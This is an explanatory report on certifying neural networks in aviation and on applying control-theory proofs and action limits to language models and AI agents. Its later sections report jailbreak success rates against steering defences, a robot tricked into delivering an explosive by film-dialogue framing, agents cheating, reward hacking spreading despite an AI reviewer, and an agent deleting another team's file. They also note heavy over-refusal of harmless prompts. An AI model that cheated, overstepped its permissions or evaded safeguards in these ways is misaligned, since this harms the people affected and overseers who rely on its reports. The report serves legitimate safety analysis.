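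### One neuron in place of the spoiler logic

The ground-spoiler rule (armed, and either legs compressed or wheels turning) is simple enough for a single neuron. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let the neuron calculate

score = 2 × armed + legs + wheels − 2.5

and deploy the spoilers if the score is positive. Armed spoilers and one sign of landing give 0.5. Without arming, the score can never exceed −0.5. The neuron is right in all eight possible cases.

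The formula keeps unarmed spoilers down, as required, because the weights for the legs and wheels add up to 2, which is less than 2.5. No single number in the formula implements this requirement. In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can point to the ones that satisfy a particular requirement.

Code coverage becomes almost meaningless. The hand-written rule needed four tests to meet MC/DC, the Level A criterion. The neuron replaces the rule's three conditions with arithmetic, so the code contains only one decision, whether the score is positive. Two tests now meet that criterion, one with every input at 1 and one with every input at 0. If training had given the legs a weight of 0.4 instead of 1, both tests would still pass, but an aircraft with armed spoilers, compressed legs and wheels not yet turning would score −0.1 and keep its spoilers down. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point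 out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can give 100% coverage of a network, since every neuron takes part in every calculation.

Neural networks are difficult to certify because the link between requirements and implementation is "statistical rather than deterministic", according to a study for EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes this phrase, but also argues that a neural network breaks the assumption that the same input always gives the same output. A network whose weights no longer change normally does give the same output each time, so it is misleading to describe the difficulty as unpredictability, as people often do.

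The training data also serves as part of the specification. Nobody can write rules for what a runway looks like in pixels, so engineers collect labelled photographs instead. If none of the photographs shows a runway under snow, the specification has a gap, just as written requirements can, and test photographs from the same collection won't reveal it.

### Domains, data and bounds

EASA's replacement for tracing and coverage begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the component may operate, such as ranges of height, speed and visibility. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) says EASA wants evidence that the domain contains no safety gaps. One suggested method is to divide the domain into small boxes and check the data and the network's behaviour in each. Splitting each condition into ten ranges gives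 100,000 boxes for five conditions and 10 billion for ten.

Developers must also show that the data is complete, accurate and correctly labelled, and keep separate sets for training and testing. They have to record how they produced each version of the network, and show that moving it from the training computers to the aircraft's hardware has not degraded it.

EASA also asks for a bound on generalisation, meaning a limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than on its training data. A simple bound from statistical learning theory is

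gap ≤ √((ln *N* + ln 20) / 2*n*)

with 95% confidence, where *n* is the number of independent training examples and *N* is the number of different networks that training could have produced. A network with 10,000 weights of 32 bits each has *N* = 2³²⁰'⁰⁰⁰. With a million examples, the bound comes to 0.33, so a network that made no mistakes in training could still be wrong a third of the time. Above about 90,000 weights the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, note that EASA's own guidance accepts that such bounds are usually too loose for large networks.

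Testing the finished network on fresh examples works better, because only one network has to be judged. If it made no errors on a million independent examples, its error rate would be put below 3 in a million. For a network that makes one decision a second, that bound would still allow about 0.01 errors an hour, a thousand times the limit for a failure with a "major" effect. The comparison is rough, because many errors would be harmless and consecutive decisions are not independent.

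The last replacement is monitoring in service. EASA (2026) tells other regulators to ask how a company will detect declining performance, changes in the incoming data and unexpected behaviour after deployment.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has objected that the planned industry standard concentrates on development processes. It would rather have measurements of the deployed neural network, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. These measurements would avoid relying on DO-178C's unproven assumption that a good process produces low failure rates, but nobody can test for long enough to demonstrate a very low rate.

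### The rules in late 2026

None of the main aviation documents on machine learning is yet a binding rule. EASA's documents use two scales that are easy to confuse. The AI levels describe how much a person is involved, from assistance (Level 1) through cooperation between a person and the system (Level 2) to advanced automation (Level 3). The design assurance levels, A to E, still describe how bad a failure would be.

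| Document | Status in autumn 2026 | Highest assurance level | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, issue 02 | Guidance, published 2024 | C | No |
| EASA proposal NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting EASA's replies to comments | Limited at first | No |
| FAA roadmap | Strategy, published 2024 | No fixed limit; starts with low levels such as D | Not in the first approvals |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | C | No |

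EASA already applies its concept paper to individual projects through special conditions. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote the agency as saying it will at first accept only applications without Level A or B components, and only networks trained offline on labelled examples.

The proposal of November 2025 would turn much of this into regulation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It sets general requirements for AI Levels 1 and 2. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical AI systems can be and prevents safety-related ones from learning continuously. This limit may be looser than the concept paper's. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on the drone website 120magl, lists systems whose failure could be catastrophic as the only ones excluded for criticality alone, so Level B systems might be allowed.

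*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The draft explores possible guidance and doesn't approve anything.

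The FAA's roadmap contains principles rather than certification rules. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and limits the first approvals to fixed models. Companies propose a specific use and agree with the FAA on the evidence needed.

SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are jointly developing the planned industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It adds a data and training stage to the usual development process, while DO-178C still applies to the software that runs the finished network. Companies cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for anything above Level C, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the planned publication date has slipped from June 2026 to 31 December. *Dependable AI-Assisted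 Engineering* (2026) found the standard still listed as a draft on 2 October. A separate analysis of reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*.

Guidance for machinery is less specific. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report, so it gives advice without setting requirements or a maximum SIL. It introduced the three classes of AI technology that the draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that engineers use only to develop one, and from AI kept separate from safety functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which committees were still drafting in 2025, is meant to add requirements. A technical specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

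IEC 61508 makes learning in service difficult, because if a safety function modified itself every day, engineers would have to return to an earlier phase of the life cycle each time. EU law doesn't rule out systems that learn in service, but the Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

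### ACAS Xu: storing every mistake

Collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case for certifying a neural network, because engineers already have the right answer for every input. ACAS X, the successor to today's airborne collision-avoidance system, issues the instruction with the highest score in a table. To build the table, its designers modelled encounters between two aircraft as a sequence of decisions with uncertain results, and a computer calculated a score for each possible instruction in each situation. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can also tell the aircraft to turn.

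The raw tables take up hundreds of gigabytes. A heavily reduced table for ACAS Xu's turns still exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small neural networks to imitate the table. Some used verifiers to check particular properties of the networks, but this did not show that a network agreed with the table everywhere, and a wrong instruction could turn an aircraft towards the aircraft it should avoid.

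Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center combine the networks with a list of the networks' mistakes and call the result a Safety Net. They tested it on two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of the time to closest approach and the previous instruction. Each network takes the distance, bearing and relative heading of the other aircraft and selects one of five instructions.

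The researchers ran every network on every state in its table, about 2.15 million states for HCAS. The networks disagreed with the table in 0.35% of them, or roughly 7,500, so the researchers stored the correct answers for those. In use, the program rounds the current situation to the nearest state in the table, then uses the stored answer if there is one and the network's answer otherwise. VCAS has 36.5 million states, and its networks were wrong in about 810,000.

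The combined system matches the table in every state the table contains. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets EASA's demand for a generalisation bound, with a gap of zero, because the network was trained on every possible input. The system would be just as correct with a poor network, but it would need a longer list of corrections.

That guarantee doesn't cover the situations between the listed states. HCAS uses 41 values for each angle, which would be 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced. Rounding could then change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees, which at a distance of 10,000 feet shifts the other aircraft's calculated position almost 800 feet sideways. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring states instead of rounding. Mathieu Damour and colleagues, who introduced Safety Nets in 2021, used verifiers to cover whole boxes of states, including those between the listed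 ones, but only for one value of the time to closest approach and one pair of aircraft speeds.

The memory savings are also less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues report 4.76 mebibytes for HCAS and 223 for VCAS, and compare these with 4 gibibytes for the table-based ACAS X, which is a far larger system. If the program only needs the best instruction in each listed state, a plain table with one byte per state would take about 2 mebibytes for HCAS and 35 for VCAS. It would behave identically and contain no neural network to certify. The network might be worthwhile in a full-sized system. The researchers estimate that each part of ACAS Xu has more than a billion states, but they have not built a system that size.

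Few other learned components could use this method, because it needs a complete table of correct answers. No such table exists for recognizing runways, for example. The Safety Net will also reproduce any bad advice in the collision-avoidance table.

### Run-time assurance

When engineers cannot list a component's mistakes in advance, they can try to catch them in operation. Run-time assurance pairs a complex controller with a simple, verified monitor that takes over when a safety limit is near. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It repeats these steps many times a second:

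1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
2. The monitor measures the state and predicts where the command could take the system before the next check.
3. If a simple fallback controller could still keep the system safe from there, the monitor lets the command through.
4. Otherwise the monitor blocks it and gives control to the fallback, which brings the system back well inside the limit.

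The pendulum with a weak motor shows how early the switch has to happen. No controller can save it once *z*, the combination of tilt and speed, passes 0.102 radians, or 5.8 degrees. Suppose the learned controller pushes outwards at full power and the fallback takes over *t* seconds after the last check. The fallback can still recover the pendulum only if *z* at that check was at most

0.204 × *e*^(−3.13*t*) − 0.102

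This angle is 4.1 degrees for a delay of 0.05 seconds and 2.7 degrees for a delay of 0.1 seconds. It reaches zero at 0.22 seconds, the time in which a small tilt doubles. The learned controller could then tip even a perfectly balanced pendulum too far to recover before the fallback acted.

The arrangement therefore needs a limit that sensors can measure, a fallback that engineers have verified, and enough time to switch. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has all three, with a human pilot as the complex controller. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain, and if the pilot has almost run out of time to avoid the ground, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up. The limit is harder to measure for a runway detector, because a monitor can't detect that the network has picked out the wrong strip of tarmac without another source, such as satellite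 navigation, to compare it with. If the monitor shared a faulty sensor with the network, it would fail too.

*Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) recommends monitoring during operation and a conventional fallback. But a safeguard doesn't automatically reduce the evidence required for a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that EASA doesn't lower the assurance level merely because the network is one part of a larger system.

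### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The most demanding public flights by learned controllers took place on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force had modified to imitate other aircraft. The aircraft already had automatic checks to stop a bad experiment by disconnecting the experimental software and returning control to a pilot.

Teams working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, trained programs in simulated dogfights, largely by reinforcement learning, and loaded them onto the X-62A. In December 2022 the programs flew it for more than 17 hours. In September 2023 one flew against a human-piloted F-16, first in defensive manoeuvres and then nose to nose, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA did not say who won, but it said that the safety pilots on board never had to switch the program off during the dogfights.

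The teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during a campaign of 21 test flights. This shows that developers can improve a learned pilot quickly between flights when a test organization controls the risk. The campaign provides little evidence of reliability, however, because there were few flights and the software kept changing. Even if no safety pilot had needed to intervene, the true intervention rate could be as high as about 13% of flights.

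The flights also didn't amount to certification for ordinary service. The Air Force accepted them as research, with trained pilots on board, a controlled test area and a conventional way to fly the aircraft home. Like the X-29, the X-62A flew under conditions that an airline couldn't reproduce.

### What regulators have accepted

The FAA's clearest step towards civil approval concerns a much more modest program, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built it to replace a conventional algorithm that needs far more computation. The company chose this function because it is Level D and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complies with the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the network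 had to meet all the usual requirements.

Progress in Europe has been slower than companies and regulators hoped. Warwick (2024) reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a camera system that spots objects. Later in 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues still expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year.

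There is no public evidence that either regulator has approved a learned function at Level A or B. They are prepared to consider only components that have fixed weights and a narrow task, and that a pilot or conventional software can overrule. An airliner's elevator computer doesn't qualify, because its failure could be catastrophic. A company that replaced the computer's control law with a small neural network could not get the network approved under ED-324, even with a valid Lyapunov proof.

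## Whether stability proofs can be stated for general-purpose AI

The pendulum proof needed a state (tilt and speed), equations for how the state changes (the dynamics), a target (upright and at rest) and a region of starting states. A small neural controller has all four, so researchers can prove it stable in simulation. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that it can search the web, run code or send messages and then read the result. To prove an agent stable, researchers must first specify its state, dynamics, target and region of starting states.

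### State, dynamics, target and region

A language model itself has both a state and dynamics. Its weights stay fixed after training, and the text so far determines the probability of every possible next token. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) take the exact state to be the intermediate results that the model stores for each earlier token. For Llama2-7B, one of the models they test, this comes to about 262,000 numbers per token, or 262 million for a conversation of 1,000 tokens, compared with ten state variables in Hyperlyve's largest proof.

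A language model is easier to analyse than a refinery in one respect, because its developer has the exact equations, although they are far too large for current verifiers. Those equations don't cover what happens once the model's output reaches something outside it. If an agent emails a supplier, the next state depends on how the supplier reacts, and nobody has equations for that. The plant, meaning the system being controlled, is whatever the agent acts on, and it changes from task to task.

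The target is harder to identify for a language model than for the pendulum. The pendulum's controller only has to hold it at its resting point, but a language model's only natural resting point is the end of its answer. A model that ended every answer immediately would be stable but useless, and a model can finish a harmful answer as reliably as a harmless one. Researchers who apply control theory to language models have therefore mostly used barrier functions and similar tools, which need a safe set instead of a target.

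For a general-purpose AI, the region covered by a stability proof would have to include every prompt a user might send. Nearby pendulum angles lead to similar motions, but prompts have no such useful measure of distance, since deleting "not" from an instruction changes one word and reverses the meaning. With Llama2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Some users also deliberately search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a guarantee for typical prompts would not be enough.

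### Perrier's linear model

Perrier, who argues that alignment needs formal control theory, illustrates the idea with a toy model of training and behaviour. Write *w* for the list of the model's weights, *u* for the change that training makes at each step, and *y* for a single score of the model's behaviour, such as its toxicity:

new *w* = *w* − *u* + training noise

*y* = *c*·*w* + measurement noise

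Here *c*·*w* is the sum of the weights *w*, each multiplied by a known coefficient from *c*. The aim is to keep *y* near a chosen value without making large changes. This is an LQG problem, so a standard formula gives the best *u*, using a filter that estimates *w* from the scores.

The formula works because the toy model leaves out most of the difficulty. In a real network, the weights multiply one another through dozens of layers, so behaviour is not a weighted sum of them. Knowing *c* would mean knowing how every weight affects behaviour, which is roughly what interpretability researchers are trying to find out. The equations also have no term for the prompt, so the toy model's toxicity is the same for every prompt.

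The filter also fails when there is more than one weight. Suppose there are two, and the score is their sum. A score of 2 could come from weights of 1 and 1, or of 5 and −3. Training noise that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount doesn't change the score, so the error in the estimate keeps growing. The steady filter in Perrier's solution therefore doesn't exist unless the noise acts in only one direction. A developer could avoid this problem by reading the weights from a file, but would still not know *c*. Even if every assumption held, the controller would have no guaranteed stability margins, as Doyle showed for LQG controllers in general.

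Perrier responds to the objection that AI systems are too complex for this kind of analysis by noting that engineers developed robust and stochastic control for uncertain systems. But robust control needs a limit on the error in the engineer's model of the system, and nobody has such a limit for models of how an AI's weights produce its behaviour. Perrier also suggests that game-theoretic methods could help with specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way people did not want. Those methods can protect an objective against disturbances or an opponent, but someone still has to supply the right objective.

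### Barriers inside the model

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, come closest to a Lyapunov proof for a language model. They treat the passage of text through the model's layers as motion over time, and let a controller adjust the internal representation of the first token. In their experiment, a toxicity score for the last token must stay at least 0.1 below a limit of 0.5. If *h* is the gap between the score and the limit, one of their functions is

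*V* = ln(*h* / (*h* − 0.1))

*V* is 0.41 when *h* is 0.3 and 2.4 when *h* is 0.11, and it grows without limit as *h* approaches 0.1. A controller that keeps *V* below any fixed value therefore keeps *h* above 0.1. Singh and colleagues prove that suitable corrections exist as long as the controller can still influence the score.

Singh and colleagues' proof is for an idealized version of the transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. This version has continuous depth instead of separate layers and does not choose tokens at random, and the proof allows corrections to be as large as necessary. Singh and colleagues state that the guarantees are "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM".

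The test model has two tokens, each a point on a circle, and the experiment uses no words. The "toxicity" of a point is 1 minus the cosine of its angle from a direction the researchers chose as safe. The safe set is therefore the arc within 60 degrees of that direction, or 53 degrees with the margin. In 150 trials no point left the wider arc, but 1.3% broke the margin, probably because the simulated controller acted in steps, while the proof assumes continuous correction.

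Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, work with real language models of up to nine billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. They collect answers that human annotators or an automated classifier have labelled as safe or unsafe, and record the model's hidden state (its internal activity at one layer) at each token.
2. They train a small neural network to separate the two groups. Its boundary becomes the edge of the safe set.
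3. While the model is writing, a program checks each new hidden state. If the state is outside the safe set, the program shifts it by the smallest amount that satisfies the barrier condition.

The labels apply to whole answers, so every token in a harmful answer counts as unsafe, even an innocent word at the start.

Tran and colleagues prove that the shift moves the hidden state towards the learned safe set. The proof assumes that the hidden state goes wherever the controller sends it. It also does not cover the text that the rest of the model produces from the shifted state. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the learned boundary being correct and is not a worst-case guarantee for text.

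They tested the method with harmful requests disguised by nine known techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and with an adaptive attack that searches for weaknesses in the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Known attacks, undefended | Known attacks, defended | Adaptive attack, undefended | Adaptive attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0% | 70% | 53% |
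| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

The training data included the nine known techniques, though with different harmful requests. The defence had not been trained on the adaptive attack, which still succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. The method is clearly useful, but a true barrier would have stopped both kinds of attack.

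Stronger steering makes the adaptive attack less successful but also makes the model less useful. On Qwen2-1.5B, the strongest setting cut the attack's success rate to 2.7%, but the model refused 77% of the harmless prompts in one test, and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56% to 38%. Even at the ordinary setting, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 25% to 13%, although Tran and colleagues describe the method as preserving the models' usefulness.

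### Predicting where a text is going

Many safeguards for language models judge one token or step at a time, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), which recommends borrowing reachability analysis from robotics. This method starts from a set of failures and works backwards to find every state that inevitably leads to one. For example, a pendulum at rest 6 degrees from upright has not fallen yet, but it is already in one of these states if its motor is too weak to stop the fall.

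Karnik and Bansal apply this to text. They count a text as a failure if an automated classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, rates it as more likely offensive than not. They replace the exact state, which is huge, with the hidden state at the latest token, and assume that the model always picks the most likely next token. They then train a neural network to predict the worst score the text will reach. The network only approximates the set of states that lead to failure, so its forecast comes without a proof.

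It works fairly well as a forecast. On Llama2-7B, the more cautious version correctly classified 98% of unsafe completions and 75% of safe ones. However, only about 14% of this model's completions were unsafe on one benchmark, and at that rate about three in five alarms would be false.

The method can also steer the text away from predicted failures. For prompts that had led to offensive answers, steering made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model. One steered answer was inoffensive but made no sense, asking the reader to imagine being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm". Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that their classifier doesn't cover misinformation, so politely worded false medical advice could be inside the safe set.

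Some properties of text are exact enough to prove. If a program rejects every token that would break the rules of a data format, every finished output provably follows those rules. A program can also provably stop a model from printing a particular password, but the proof covers only that exact string, and the model could still reveal the password by printing it backwards.

### From text to consequences

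In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) try to cover what happens after the model has answered. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with cooking. The chatbot suggests putting the food in a bowl, and several messages later the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. The state therefore has to include the world and the child's beliefs and intentions as well as the chatbot's internal state.

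Bajcsy and Fisac define a failure as any state in which a critical human need goes unmet, for instance because someone is injured or financially ruined. A chatbot can't observe most such states, so they substitute a set of internal states in which the AI judges that a failure may have occurred. The standards for that judgment could come from designers' rules, common sense learned in training, user feedback, or guesses about users' unstated needs.

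The safety filter works like the Simplex architecture: a monitor blocks any action from which a fallback policy could not recover. If the monitor accepts the starting state and people behave within a predicted range, the AI's internal state provably never enters the substitute failure set.

This protects people only if the AI's estimates always include the true situation as a possibility. If the chatbot's estimates never allow for a metal bowl, the microwave can catch fire without contradicting the theorem. The monitor that Bajcsy and Fisac describe as perfect can also fail, because its equation averages over what the AI might observe next. If an action leaves a safety margin of 3 in half the cases and −1 in the other half, the average is 1, so the monitor accepts an action that fails half the time. Bajcsy and Fisac expect researchers to be limited to statistical assurances for the foreseeable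 future.

Robots are a more promising case because some consequences of the AI's commands, such as collisions, can be described geometrically. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), the language model GPT-4o controls a small wheeled robot. A filter calculates where the robot could be over the next several time steps and checks those positions against the obstacles. The calculation requires a model of the robot's motion, which the filter builds from data, but no model of GPT-4o, because the proof can treat GPT-4o as a source of arbitrary commands.

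Avoiding obstacles is only part of safety. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots run by large general-purpose models, known as foundation models, need safeguards that take account of context. George Pappas, the senior author, explains in Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine, but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. The same article describes how researchers got an AI-controlled robot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. A robot could deliver such a device without hitting any obstacles. Robey and colleagues recommend explicit rules for the AI, safety checks at several stages and training data about safety, none of which is a proof.

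Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, combine context with a proof. A designer writes rules in ordinary language, such as not harming people. A separate language model, which users cannot prompt, uses a map of the robot's surroundings to turn the rules into formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. One formula might require that the robot never enter region 2. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against the formulas and replaces the plan if it breaks any of them.

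The theorem guarantees that the final plan satisfies the formulas, whatever the robot's own language model proposed. In tests with prompts designed to defeat the safeguards, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to under 2.5%. If the checking program works as proved, the remaining failures presumably came from formulas or maps that did not match what the designer meant. Ravichandran and colleagues accept that safety depends on this match.

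Some failures, such as those involving liquids, are hard to describe with equations. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) addresses them with a learned model that compresses camera images into 544 numbers and a learned classifier that identifies which states are failures. An exact reachability calculation in 544 dimensions is intractable, so the method approximates it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses the further problem that the learned model's predictions may be wrong.

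### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious version of the idea. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the pendulum example, the three parts were the equation of motion, the rule that the tilt must stay below 0.2 radians, and the barrier argument.

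David Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, set out in 2024 to build a "gatekeeper" that would check other AI systems in this way. Its intended applications included electricity grids, which are a sensible choice because engineers already have equations and voltage limits for them. Even so, grids can still fail badly, as the Iberian blackout showed.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objected that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules on which to build a world model. Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replied that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and safe design rules. Other critics answered that scientists cannot derive everyday events from the fundamental laws without relying on observation.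 For example, nobody could use quantum field theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure.

Control engineers can work with incomplete models of physics because margins cover moderate errors. A world model can be incomplete too, but someone needs to be able to say how wrong it might be. Engineers can often do this for a model of a motor or a wing, but nobody can do it for a model of a person reading an email.

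Omohundro's better reply is that engineers can design systems to be provable instead of verifying existing ones. An untrusted AI would submit each program or design with a proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof. Omohundro mainly wants to protect infrastructure from attacks by AI, using software that has no security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets.

One critic agreed that such proofs could work for a program's own behaviour, such as showing that it never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that a program does no harm elsewhere. A series of ordinary requests might trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server, and ruling this out would require a model of that server, including the bug. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless would similarly require a model of the human body.

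Another critic pointed out that a hostile AI could simply act outside the protected infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem. The final design he envisions requires every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that the most dangerous. The guarantee would therefore depend on worldwide enforcement as well as proofs.

### What cheap proofs change

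Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since gone well beyond that. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open problem about how hard it is to approximate solutions to optimization problems. Scott Aaronson describes the proof in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). It has a version for Lean, a program that checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

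This progress greatly strengthens one of the three parts, the verifier. Proofs about software should take much less effort. AI may also become good at finding Lyapunov functions, which are useful no matter how they are found, as long as the proof passes verification.

A proof about an AI agent needs a model of the world the agent acts in, and there is no agreed, exact statement of what to prove. The mathematical conjecture needed no such model, and mathematicians had agreed on its exact statement long before anyone proved it. Most refinery control loops also had no equations describing them, so proofs would not have helped with those loops even if producing them took no effort.

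When proofs are easier to produce, it also becomes more important to read the specification carefully, especially if an AI wrote it. For example, an agent can satisfy "Every payment the agent makes is below £100" by making no payments or by making a million payments of £99.

The following examples show roughly how far proofs could go at present.

| Requirement | Is there an exact statement? | Prospect of a proof |
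|---|---|---|
| A program never writes outside its own memory | Yes | Feasible if developers design the program for it |
| A robot never touches a mapped obstacle | Yes | Feasible, given limits on the errors in the map and the motion model |
| No prompt of up to 100 tokens makes a large model's likeliest answer offensive, according to a given classifier | Yes | Far beyond current verifiers |
| An agent's emails never mislead their readers | No | None until someone defines "mislead" |
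| An agent never causes serious harm | No | None until someone defines the harm and models the world |

Larger computers and better provers could eventually help with the third requirement, though the classifier might still be wrong about what is offensive. They would not help with the last two. A definition of "mislead" would have to work for tasks and readers that nobody listed in advance, because people use general-purpose AI for such tasks.

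## Limits on action and certification for general-purpose AI

A mechanical stop limits how far an aircraft's elevator can move, whatever the software commands. A company can similarly restrict an AI agent without proving anything about the language model inside it. The company decides which files and tools the agent can use, which other computers it can contact, how much money it can spend, and how much computing time it can use.

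### An agent's authority

These limits have a size, a rate and a duration, like the limits on an actuator's authority. Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and the bank refuses payments above £100 and allows at most twenty a day. If the agent goes wrong and nobody notices for two days, it can lose at most £4,000. If the company can afford that loss, the limits protect it however badly the model behaves.

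The model can't relax this limit, because the bank enforces it. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang, a researcher at the security company Cogent, recommends putting security limits outside the model for this reason. Dang told five frontier models (the most capable available) to cheat, and found that one fixed rule, applied whenever a model tried to use a tool, cut successful cheats by about 79%. That is a useful result under severe conditions, but it reduces the risk by a factor of only about five, and a safety function needs a factor of at least ten to reach even the lowest SIL.

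Most of the actions that make agents useful are harder to limit than payments. An elevator only moves up and down, so an engineer can work out the effect of every position it can reach. Nobody can do this for an agent that writes and runs code, because a single permission covers actions with very different effects. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The task required permission to delete files, and the agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A better limit would have been to delete nothing that anyone else was using, but enforcing that requires knowing what the other teams are doing.

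Code can also give an agent more authority than its own permissions suggest. If an engineer later runs a program that the agent wrote, the program acts with the engineer's permissions. Unlike the 737 MAX's MCAS, an agent can gain authority through people too. An agent that can only send email can still ask a clerk to move money, so its real authority includes whatever the people who read its emails will do for it.

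AI agents acted beyond their test environments in 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), Reuters (December 2026) and Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*.

One possible safeguard is a second agent that checks the first. Like any protection layer, it helps much less if both tend to fail together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Adding an AI reviewer did not stop the spread. After the reviewer had rejected a cheat that agents could see, 34% of them cheated.

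### Mistakes that people can undo

Whether a limit is tight enough depends on what the agent acts on, just as the same weak motor was harmless on a hanging pendulum but inadequate on an upright one. If an agent breaks a program, someone can usually restore an earlier version, but nobody can reliably get back medical records it emails to the wrong address, so even a limit of one email a day would be too loose.

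*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, provides some evidence on how often people can repair the damage. It collects 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts. A language model rated 79% of them as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss, 17% as costly to recover from, and 3.4% (121 incidents) as irreversible or critical. Nobody verified the reports or knows how many runs went well, so 3.4% is not the chance that an agent does serious harm. Many of the reports also come from sites used by programmers, who routinely keep old versions of their work. Recovery may therefore be more common in these reports than it would be in hospitals or electricity grids, where people can't undo harm by restoring an earlier version.

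Even in programming, the environment rarely recovers by itself. A house cools when the furnace stops, but a deleted file stays deleted until somebody notices and restores it. That person is in effect a slow second controller. An undo button doesn't help much until someone finds the mistake, and if agents make 1,000 changes an hour while reviewers can check only 50, 950 unchecked changes accumulate every hour.

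### The case for resilience

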